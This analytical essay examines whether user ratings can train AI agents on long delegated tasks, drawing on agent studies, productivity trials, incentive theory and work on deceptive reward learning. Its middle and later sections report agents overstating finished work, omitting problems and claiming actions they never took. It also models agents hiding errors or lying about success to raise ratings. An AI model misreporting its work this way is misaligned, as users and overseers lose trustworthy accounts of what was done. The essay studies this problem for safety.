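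In some of these disagreements, the user was right. In 40% of the lower-scoring attempts at tasks that change a site, the agent stopped because the user had asked to see a draft or review the result first. The checker counted all of these attempts as failures, but users considered 62% of them done. In one, a cautious client wanted a fixed price before sending an offer to a freelancer, so the agent prepared an $1,800 offer and left it unsent. The attempt got no credit from the checker and 2 out of 5 from the client, who gave another model 5 out of 5 for stopping at the same point, so the ratings were inconsistent too. In another case, the agent never sent a listing to a group chat as the task required, but a program that checked only the search settings gave it full marks.

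A simulated user is also a doubtful stand-in for a real one. Two people rated 990 of the outputs, and each gave exactly the same score as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point almost 80% of the time. More importantly, the simulated users could see the full original instruction when rating. On information tasks, where the user can read the whole answer, this helped produce a fairly strong correlation of 0.59 between satisfaction and the share of requirements met. The correlation would probably be weaker for real people who couldn't list the requirements in advance.

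### Real users and coding benchmarks

Chen and colleagues collected star ratings on OpenHands from real users working on their own software. They randomly varied which model ran the agent and compared the ratings with benchmark scores. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers then sorted users' work into seven types and matched each type with a benchmark. For the two Claude models, users tended to see the most improvement in the types of work where benchmark scores had risen most, with a correlation of 0.66. But GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, while users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of work. The largest discrepancy was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark and about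 18 points behind in users' ratings.

The paper reports the correlation for this second comparison as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, and calls it weak and negative. But the seven pairs of figures it prints give a correlation of about +0.30, which changes to −0.35 if one type of work, fixing automated builds, is left out. With only seven points, some based on as few as 35 ratings, the correlation can't show whether users' ratings and benchmarks agree.

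Disagreement between the benchmarks and the ratings would not prove the users wrong either. The benchmarks mostly test an agent working alone on a well-specified task, whereas these users sent a median of ten messages per session and could change their minds as they went. Their behaviour fits their ratings. In sessions with GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages and there were 16% fewer uploads of code to a repository, which the researchers took as a sign that people were giving up. Such uploads were also among the best predictors of a high rating, so users seem to have cared about finished work as well as a pleasant conversation. But nobody checked whether the code in the rated sessions worked, so a five-star session might have contained a serious bug that the study had no means of finding.

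### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experts can misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Researchers at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

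The programmers had a fairly good sense of how long tasks took. They recorded their time on each task, which the researchers could check against screen recordings, and their predictions for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. But like people who review vacuum cleaners, they had no direct comparison. Each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

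This evidence about satisfaction with delegated work is indirect, because the programmers mostly worked alongside the AI in a code editor and the researchers asked them about speed, not satisfaction. Some programmers said working with AI took less effort, which would be a good reason to like it even if it were slower.

The finding that AI slowed programmers down is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for ten programmers from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

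People may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up, even if it no longer slows them down. When the first trial came out, METR (2025) already considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and let them produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. But the survey didn't measure respondents' actual gains, so it can't show how large the typical error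 is now.

### Comparing the judges

The studies used different judges, gave them different evidence, and defined success in different ways.

| Study | Who judged | What they could see | What counted as success | Did their opinions match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The agents' real clients | Items and prices in all four markets | More deals, better prices | No clear match, in a small sample |
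| Bodhwani and colleagues | Three outside raters | The customer's side of the chat | Correct changes to a database | No |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated users with the full task | The final reply, then the changed site | Requirements of the original task | Weakly at first, better after seeing the site |
| Chen and colleagues | Real users | Their session and their own code | Scores on separate benchmarks | For one pair of models, unclear for the other |
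| Becker and colleagues | The programmers themselves | All of the work, done one way | Time per task | No |

No study in the table combines a real customer, a job lasting days and a full audit of the result. The programming tasks in the METR trial took two hours on average, and a typical customer service conversation had about 30 messages. Applying these findings to a two-day migration is therefore an extrapolation.

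The two studies that checked individual results have opposite flaws, which helps in estimating how well a real customer could judge a result. Bodhwani and colleagues' raters knew less than a customer would, since they had no stake in the request and were told to rate their feelings. Li and colleagues' simulated users knew more than most customers, because they had a complete description of the task. Before seeing what had changed, the raters would rate a successful attempt above a failed one about 44% of the time, and the simulated users about 62%. If a real customer falls between the two groups, a reward based on that customer's first impression would favor the successful attempt only slightly more often than a coin toss would, and perhaps less often.

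## What changes as the delegated task gets longer

Most of the agents in these studies did work that would take a person minutes or a couple of hours, but agents can now do much longer jobs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's latest estimates of models' time horizon in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder, mostly software tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

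The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Horizons also seem much shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style estimates at an 80% success rate are 33 times what OpenAI finds in its internal work and 41 times what Google finds. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

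METR's 27-hour tasks have answers that an evaluator can check, but many delegated jobs don't. The time horizon is the task length at which half of all attempts fail, so a user who delegates a job of that length has good reason to want to know whether theirs failed.

### A smaller share of the work gets checked

Suppose a migration takes 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of a hidden error. The owner checks 10 steps at random and recognises any error among them. The chance that all 200 steps are sound is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, while the chance that the 10 checked steps are all sound is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. So nine owners in ten find nothing wrong, although 87% of the migrations contain an error. A clean check should raise an owner's confidence that the whole job is sound only from 13.4% to 14.8%.

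| Steps in the task | Chance that every step is sound | Chance that the check finds nothing | Average number of errors the owner misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 13% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | Almost zero | 90% | 19.9 |

If the owner always checks 10 steps, the check goes equally well however long the task is. As the task gets longer, the work gets worse, but the owner's experience of checking it doesn't change.

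The check still provides some information. A more careful agent that makes a hidden error in only 0.1% of steps would do the whole job soundly 82% of the time, compared with 13% for this agent. Owners would find nothing wrong 99% of the time with the careful agent and 90% of the time with this one. The agents therefore differ by 69 percentage points in how often the work is sound, but by only 9 points in how often owners find nothing wrong. With thousands of ratings, a developer could still tell which agent was better.

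That depends on the owner picking steps at random, and few people do, because they check the steps that are easiest to check. If the errors are concentrated in the other steps, the ratings might not distinguish the two agents at all, however many are collected.

The example is also too pessimistic in one way, because a good check doesn't have to cover each step separately. Comparing the record totals takes a minute and covers thousands of copying operations. A user who knows which outcome to check can therefore check tasks that are too long to review step by step.

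### The agent chooses what the user reads

With a short task, the user can check the agent's report against the work. After 200 steps, the report may be most of what the user ever sees, and the agent chooses what goes in it. Ten steps picked at random include an error about 10% of the time, but an agent that picks which ten to describe can leave out every error without writing a false sentence.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argued that this kind of selection is already common. In his experience, models oversell their work, play down or omit problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They do so mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or hard to check with a program. They tend to skip the trickier parts, where nobody can see at a glance whether the work is complete. The final message often contains a long list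 of what the model did, sometimes with checkmarks, and may include a limitations section that mentions a gap without making clear that the model skipped part of the task.

Some details link the problem to task length. Claude Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of its 200,000-token context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning it. Penalties for long outputs or for running out of context may also have encouraged them to stop.

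The argument rests mainly on one researcher's extensive use of two models that Anthropic has since superseded, along with other people's impressions. Greenblatt acknowledges this and adds that running agents unsupervised for long periods on unusually hard problems probably makes the behaviour more common and easier to see. People who work closely with an agent on typical programming tasks should encounter it much less often. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year, but expected it to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

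One employee of an AI developer, replying to the essay, accepted its observations but thought they should be weighed against better news: current models don't seem to plot against their developers and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed about the admissions, having found that models usually give an honest no when asked "did you complete the full instructions?" Another reader objected to the comparison with a dishonest colleague, arguing that a manager who sees a hundred junior employees make the same beginner's mistake doesn't conclude that the young are pathological. Others thought that large human organisations reward the appearance of competence in much the same way, or that part of the problem was a lack of ability. Several readers added their own cases, including one who had never seen Opus 4.6 finish restructuring code used in more than about a hundred places,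 or acknowledge that it hadn't finished.

An omission that the user doesn't notice earns the same rating whether the agent was lazy, confused or not capable enough. For a training signal, the dispute about motives therefore matters less than how common such omissions are, which one person's experience can't establish.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling delegated work, with 6,623 separate failures among them. In 10.3% of these failures, the agent had reported actions it never took. One user later found that 1 of 15 files hadn't been updated, although the agent had said it had been. In another 4.5%, the agent stopped early, and in 15.4% it kept running without making progress.

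These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misreport, and they exclude false reports that nobody caught, of which there could be many. The researchers also gave 73 experienced users short descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice, and users who had never encountered a particular kind of failure thought it harder to notice than users who had. Better models misreported less often in the study by Li and colleagues, though on much shorter jobs.

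### Faults appear after the rating

A programmer who accepts a line of suggested code may run it within the minute. A longer job tends to produce something that people will rely on for months or years, such as a database, and most of the evidence about its quality appears while they are using it. Suppose each undiscovered fault in a database migration has the same chance of coming to light on any given day, and half the faults have appeared after 90 days. If the owner rates the work two days after delivery, only 1.5% of the faults will have appeared, compared with 21% after a month.

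Greenblatt describes a shorter version of this delay. Work with an agent on a hard-to-check task often felt like decent progress, but later turned out to have gone much less well. Greenblatt is an expert and was looking for problems, yet still judged the work too favorably at first. A rating given at that point would have rewarded the agent.

Developers could ask for the rating later, which is the idea behind hindsight feedback. But late ratings go out of date when models change quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then by the time a rating arrives six months later, agents can do tasks about three times as long, and the developer has probably replaced the model that was rated. Someone also has to trace the late complaint to the job that caused it, after staff and other software have changed the database many times.

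### One rating for thousands of actions

Even an accurate rating is hard to learn from if it covers too much. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update to the model after a task of n actions is proportional to

(R − b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ),

where R is the reward for the whole task, b is the average reward, and each g is the change to the model's parameters that would make one of the actions more likely. Every action gets the same multiplier. A good rating reinforces the blunders along with everything else, and the method relies on blunders turning up more often in badly rated tasks, so that over many tasks the undeserved credit cancels out.

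Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an account of how the company trained its coding agent, reports that a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one example, the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls. The mistake has almost no effect on the final reward, so training barely discourages it. The reward can show that something went wrong, but it is "a noisy signal for where it went wrong".

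Suppose, as a rough model, that each of n actions contributes independently and equally to the variation in a task's rating. The correlation between any one action's contribution and the rating is then 1/√n, and the number of rated tasks needed to detect it grows in proportion to n. With 10 actions, a standard statistical test needs about 80 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting one action's contribution. With 200 actions, it needs about 1,600, and each rating requires 20 times as much work from the agent. Learning the same amount about one action therefore takes 400 times as much agent work when the task is 20 times as long. Real training is more efficient than this, because each rating provides information about many actions at once and similar decisions recur within a task. A few actions also matter far more than the rest, which makes their effects easier to detect.

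Ratings become scarcer as tasks get longer. Suppose a service can run 1,000 hours of agent work a day and users rate 5% of tasks, roughly the response rate on OpenHands. The developer gets 3,000 ratings a day if each task takes a minute, but only about one a day if each task takes two days.

Automatic tests share part of this problem, since a test result is also one number for a long series of actions. But a developer can test hundreds of attempts at the same task and compare the successes with the failures. The owner of the small firm orders one migration and rates it once, so the developer has nothing to compare the rating with and can't tell whether four stars reflect the agent's choices, a messy old database or a customer who never gives five stars.

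Cursor's remedy is to give feedback at the point where the agent went wrong. For the missing tool, the developers insert a short hint at that turn, such as a reminder of the available tools. They then train the model to assign the same probabilities to its next action without the hint as it does with it. This works because the error message shows where the hint belongs. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication, where someone reading the transcript can recognise a lapse. But an agent that never tests whether a backup can be restored triggers no error message, so someone would first have to notice the missing step.

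### Approval during the task becomes routine

When an agent asks permission as it works, a long task produces hundreds of clicks on "approve", each for a single action the agent has just proposed. If developers could treat these clicks as ratings, they would have plentiful feedback on individual steps.

Published figures suggest that users' approval clicks carry very little information. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone proves nothing, because most requests are probably for harmless commands. So Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but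 about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Suppose that 1 command in 100 is dangerous. If users approve 97% of all requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the chance that an approved command is dangerous is

0.01 × 0.864 / 0.97 = 0.0089,

or 0.89%, compared with 1% before anyone looked at it. Late in a session, when people approve 95% of dangerous commands, it is 0.98%. A reward based on these approvals would hardly distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, however many millions of clicks went into it.

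The experiment may make people look more careless than they are. The testers worked in a test environment where a disastrous command could destroy nothing of their own, and they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also making the case for a product change, an automated check that replaces most of the requests and that blocked 89% of the same commands. However, neither point readily explains why refusals fell as the sessions went on, which is the finding that matters most for long tasks. (People who take longer over a session might differ from those who don't, so fatigue isn't the only possible cause.)

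Experienced users give fewer individual approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. A summary of the study posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving every action, they seem to step in when something looks wrong. This is a sensible use of attention, and developers can probably learn more from an interruption than from a click on "approve". But developers then get little feedback on the other steps, including those that went wrong without looking wrong.

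People are more discerning about larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is short, comes before the work, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, so approval may be a useful sign that the agent understood the job. But approval can't show whether the agent then followed the plan, and departures from the agreed course made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit.

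### Richer feedback from longer tasks

Longer tasks can also make quality easier to judge, because a finished system goes into daily use, where people can see it fail. One reply to Greenblatt gave the example of a strategy memo, which nobody can judge on the day but whose predictions can be checked six months later. Work that is hard to check now may be easier to check later, and developers already learn about some of the results through complaints and follow-up requests.

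In the migration example, suppose each customer has a 2% chance of calling the firm in a given month. If 100 records are missing, the chance that at least one of the customers whose records are missing calls in the first month is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If only five are missing, it is 10%. Large failures therefore show up in use sooner than small ones, which is roughly the order in which a developer would want to learn about them.

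Later work can expose faults even faster. The owner's next request was about a mailing list. If the agent reports sending the first newsletter to 4,900 addresses, the owner can compare that number with the 5,000 customers the firm is supposed to have. The product of a long task may get a second check like this every week, from people who weren't trying to check anything, whereas a single line of code rarely gets one.

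The developer can use this evidence only if they are still collecting feedback when the customer calls or the newsletter goes out, and can trace the problem back to the migration. If training uses only the five-star rating from the second day, the model learns nothing from the call. Even with later feedback, a problem with the backup could go unnoticed because daily use doesn't test it.

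## What optimisation does with a biased score

Most of the studies so far used ratings to measure finished work. A rating that correlates with quality at 0.2 is a poor measure of it, but merely recording the rating does no harm. Training, however, changes the agent to raise its ratings, and things other than quality can raise them too. Simple mathematics shows when training on a weak score improves the work and when it makes the work worse.

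### Choosing the best-rated attempt

The mildest form of optimisation is selection. Suppose a developer has an agent attempt the same migration 100 times, collects a rating for each attempt, and keeps the best-rated one as an example to train on. Measure quality and score in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an attempt with score s has an expected quality of ρs, so the best-scoring of n attempts has an expected quality of

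ρ × m(n),

where m(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. As long as ρ is positive, choosing the best-rated attempt improves quality on average, however weak the rating is.

To see what else improves, let the score be

S = 0.3Q + 0.9P + noise,

where Q is quality, P is presentation, and all three terms on the right are independent with a variance of 1. The variance of S is then 0.09 + 0.81 + 1 = 1.9, and its correlation with quality is 0.3/√1.9, or 0.22. The best of 100 attempts is therefore 0.55 standard deviations above average in quality and 1.64 above average in presentation.

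With unlimited raters the noise averages out, and the gains rise to 0.79 in quality and 2.38 in presentation. Presentation still gains three times as much because the score still gives it three times the weight. The developer can't realistically make up for this with more attempts either. With one rating per attempt, the best of 100 would gain 1.64 in quality if the weights were reversed. Matching that with the original weights would take more than ten trillion attempts.

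So far the score has been inefficient but not harmful, because quality and presentation varied independently. Suppose instead that their correlation is −0.5, as it might be if attempts that skipped the checks tended to have long, confident reports. Higher-quality attempts then tend to have worse presentation, and the score rewards the lower-quality ones.

| What the developer selects on, best of 100 | Gain in quality | Gain in presentation |
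|---|---|---|
| Quality itself, presentation independent | 2.51 | 0 |
| One rating each, independent | 0.55 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited ratings, independent | 0.79 | 2.38 |
| One rating each, correlation −0.5 | −0.29 | 1.47 |
| Unlimited ratings, correlation −0.5 | −0.47 | 2.37 |

In the last two rows, the winning attempt is worse than an average one, and collecting more ratings makes it even worse. With these weights, selection helps only when the correlation between quality and presentation is above −1/3.

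The formula also assumes that quality and presentation are normally distributed, which makes extreme values of either rare. An agent can claim almost anything in a report, so extreme presentation may be much more common than extreme quality. The highest scores would then come almost entirely from presentation, and choosing among more attempts could eventually stop improving quality.

### A fixed budget of effort

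Selection works with whatever attempts the agent happens to make. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes how the agent spends its time, and time spent polishing the report isn't available for counting records. Let q be the share of effort that goes into quality and p the share that goes into presentation, with q + p = 1. If both have diminishing returns, the score might be

S = 0.3√q + 0.9√p.

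The score is highest when a little more effort would raise it by the same amount whether spent on q or p. This means 0.3/√q = 0.9/√p, or p = 9q, so the best-scoring agent puts one tenth of its effort into quality.

If an agent starts training with an even split, its score rises from 0.85 to 0.95, an improvement of 12%, while the quality it produces, √q, falls from 0.71 to 0.32, a drop of 55%. The rating itself doesn't change, and at every stage of training more quality would still have raised the score, but more presentation would have raised it further.

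Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics said that teachers would stop promoting curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. In the standard theory of the time, a worker had a single task and a bonus made the worker try harder at it. When a worker has several tasks, a bonus also determines how the worker divides attention among them, so the case for rewarding one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

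Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home remodelling contractor is close to delegated work. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that the job is worthless without attention to detail, and that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. They proved that the best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's instructions. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. The result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on the usual argument against bonuses,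 which is that they expose workers to luck.

The conclusion is this extreme because the contractor finds an hour on either task equally tiring. In the square-root example, the contractor still puts a tenth of the effort into quality because of diminishing returns. But the advice that follows is fairly general. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* recommends that firms consider using no incentives when a job mixes easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks.

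Leaving satisfaction out of an AI agent's reward is like paying the contractor a fixed wage. Earlier training has already taught the model to do useful work and follow instructions, so, like the contractor, it will still put some effort into the migration. The comparison holds more closely the better that training was, but a model that was already skipping the checks would keep skipping them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence from the electronics industry, where some firms sell through independent representatives on commission and others employ their own sales staff. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the best predictor of whether a firm used its own staff was how difficult it was to measure what each salesperson sold. This fits the theory that employers should weaken incentives where measurement is poor, though a survey of existing arrangements can't rule out other reasons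 for them.

### How far the score points away from quality

George Baker proposed a way to put a number on the distortion in 2002. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives a version of it that is easy to apply here. Treat the value of each kind of effort as an arrow, d, and its effect on the score as another arrow, y. The measure is the squared cosine of the angle β between them,

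cos²β = (d·y)² / [(d·d)(y·y)].

The measure is 1 when the arrows point the same way, as they do if the score is a multiple of the true value, and 0 when they are at right angles. If only quality matters, d is (1, 0). With y at (0.3, 0.9), the measure is 0.09/0.9, or one tenth. The effort example gave the same fraction because an agent with these diminishing returns divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

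In Budde's model the worker also decides how hard to work, and effort has a cost. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the squared cosine is the share of the greatest possible net gain that an employer can get by setting the best possible bonus on the measure. An employer who rewards the score in the example can therefore get at most 10% of the net gain that a perfect measure would allow.

That figure is based on the assumption that presentation is worthless in itself, which is too harsh because a clear report is useful to the owner. If a point of presentation is worth half as much as a point of quality, d becomes (1, 0.5) and the measure rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The ideal agent would then put 20% of its effort into presentation, compared with the 90% that the score encourages. The distortion in a satisfaction score therefore depends partly on what the user values and partly on what the user can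 check.

The strength of the incentive matters too. Gibbons and Kaplan's *Formal Measures in Informal Management* gives the best bonus rate in a model of this kind as the length of arrow d divided by the length of arrow y, multiplied by cos β. In the example, this is 1/3. At a bonus rate of b, the agent's work is worth 0.3b and costs 0.45b² in effort, which gives the following results.

| Bonus rate | Score | Value of the work minus its cost |
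|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.15 |

Optimising lightly for a biased score improves the quality of the work a little, but optimising too strongly makes it worse than not optimising at all. The score rises steadily throughout, so a developer would need some other measure of quality to know when to stop.

These figures are too pessimistic for some kinds of work because they treat quality and presentation as separate jobs, when doing one can make the other easier. For example, an agent that has compared the record totals has something concrete to put in its report. Budde works through a case in which effort on either task makes the other easier, and shows that the cosine measure then underestimates how useful a distorted score is. With the cost function from that case, the score in the migration example would achieve 48% of the greatest possible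 gain instead of 10%. If the effect has the same strength but each task makes the other harder, the best bonus on the score is negative. A negative bonus would reward bad reports, which nobody would want, so the developer should ignore the score. The weights on quality and presentation are the same in all these cases, so knowing what raises ratings isn't enough to predict what training on them will do.

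### When the rater sees only part of the work

These models give quality some fixed weight in the score. They don't cover where that weight comes from or what happens when the agent can influence what the rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rater compares pairs of attempts but sees only partial evidence of what happened in each, such as a log file. From that, the rater forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good each attempt was, and usually prefers the one that seems better. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it teaches the agent to maximise how good its work appears to be on average, given the rater's beliefs.

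For any way of behaving, the averages satisfy

true value = apparent value − overestimate + underestimate,

where the overestimate is how much the rater overrates attempts that look better than they are, and the underestimate is how much the rater underrates attempts that look worse. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the agent that would truly be best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the trained agent raises the overestimate and looks better than the best agent would.
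- **Overjustification** means that it lowers the underestimate, so the rater is better informed, but the work itself is worth less.

Their main theorem is that if the agent that looks best isn't truly best, it must commit at least one of these failures. That agent has a higher apparent value than the truly best agent but a lower true value, so by the equation, its overestimate minus its underestimate must be larger. Either its overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is lower, which is overjustification, or both. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions.

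In one example, an agent has to install graphics card drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads the log. Installing the drivers and stopping there is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the result is worth −4. The agent can also run the installation in a way that hides any error message. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the rater would dislike the concealment as well as the failure.

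Suppose that the installation works half the time. An agent that logs everything earns 11 or −4, an average of 3.5, and an agent that hides errors earns 11 or −5, an average of 3. But when the agent hides a failure, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as it wouldn't if the agent had stopped after the drivers. If the rater considers the two explanations equally likely, the log looks worth −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, more than the 3.5 for honest logging, so training selects it.

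Making the rater more suspicious works in this case, but only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Suspicion also causes problems when an honest agent has a good reason to be silent. This happens, for example, if the installation works only 10% of the time, so the right decision is to stop after the drivers, but the rater is 90% sure that silence means concealment.

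| What the agent does | Works 50% of the time, rater 50% suspicious: true value | Apparent value | Works 10% of the time, rater 90% suspicious: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, training selects the agent that attempts the hopeless installation and logs the failure. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of real value to prove that it has nothing to hide. In a migration, such an agent might spend a day documenting every copied record for a suspicious owner when it should be testing the backup.

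Another of their examples is closer to the untested backup. The agent has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a mathematics package whose installer reports only errors, so the log doesn't mention NumPy whether the agent installs it successfully or skips it. With a 50% chance of success, trying to install NumPy is worth 3 points on average and skipping it is worth 1. But if the rater is 90% confident that a log with no mention of NumPy means it was installed, skipping it looks worth 5.5. Training then teaches the agent to skip NumPy, because that avoids the risk of a visible error.

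### What the theorem assumes about the rater

Lang and colleagues assume raters who are in some ways better than real ones. These raters know what they value, work out the average value of everything that might have happened, and choose the better-looking attempt more reliably when the difference seems larger. Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons and, for the main theorem, that the same events always produce the same log. They call this picture of the rater optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The raters can hold almost any beliefs, including well-reasoned ones, as long as those beliefs depend on the log rather than on knowledge of how this particular agent behaves.

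In the theory, what the rater sees depends on what happened, and never directly on what the agent says about it. This omission matters a great deal for delegated work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address it in *RLHS*. They point out that a user who rates advice straight away is rating a prediction of how things will turn out, which the conversation has just influenced. The agent can thus raise its rating by making the user more optimistic, without improving the outcome. They describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

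A small change to the CUDA example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the rater sees no log, only a sentence from the agent, and gives a claim of success an 80% chance of being true and a 20% chance of hiding a failure. The rater then scores the claim at 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.8 points, whether or not it is true. An agent that always claims success averages 7.8 points, compared with only 1.9 for one that admits its failures, although the honest agent's work is better. Lying after a failure raises the agent's score as long as the rater gives a claim of success more than about a 6% chance of being true.

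### What would restore correct learning

This problem would disappear if raters saw everything. In theory, it would also disappear if they reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves. They could then judge it correctly without reading the log, because they would know how often the agent fails when the log shows no error. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

A less demanding option is to keep the rater's limited view and correct for it. If the developer knew what a rater believes after each possible log, training could look for values that explain the rater's choices given those beliefs. Whether this recovers the rater's true values depends on the task, because the choices depend only on an average over everything the rater thinks might have happened. Two sets of values that produce the same averages also produce the same feedback. In the NumPy example, the correct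 values can be recovered. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. More feedback therefore can't show that the rater would prefer honest logging when the installation succeeds, and some values that fit the feedback perfectly would still reward hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training produced suboptimal behaviour in all four test cases, while corrected training produced the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that case too. They also proved that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But nobody has a full description of what a shop owner believes after reading a migration report, and those beliefs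 differ from owner to owner.

Their theory also supports the distinction between noise and bias. Suppose the rater's view is noisy, but each possible course of events still produces statistically distinct observations. If the rater reasons well about the noise, enough comparisons will recover the true values. More comparisons don't recover missing information, because none of them reflect it.

### What the models leave out

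Real training stops well short of the optimum. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and they test it before release. These limits act like the low bonus rate in the earlier table, which did some good where a higher rate did harm. Training can also make an agent more capable, whereas the effort example held its total budget fixed. A larger budget could make up for some of the distortion, but an agent that spends a tenth of its budget on quality would need five times the original budget to do as well as it had with an even split.

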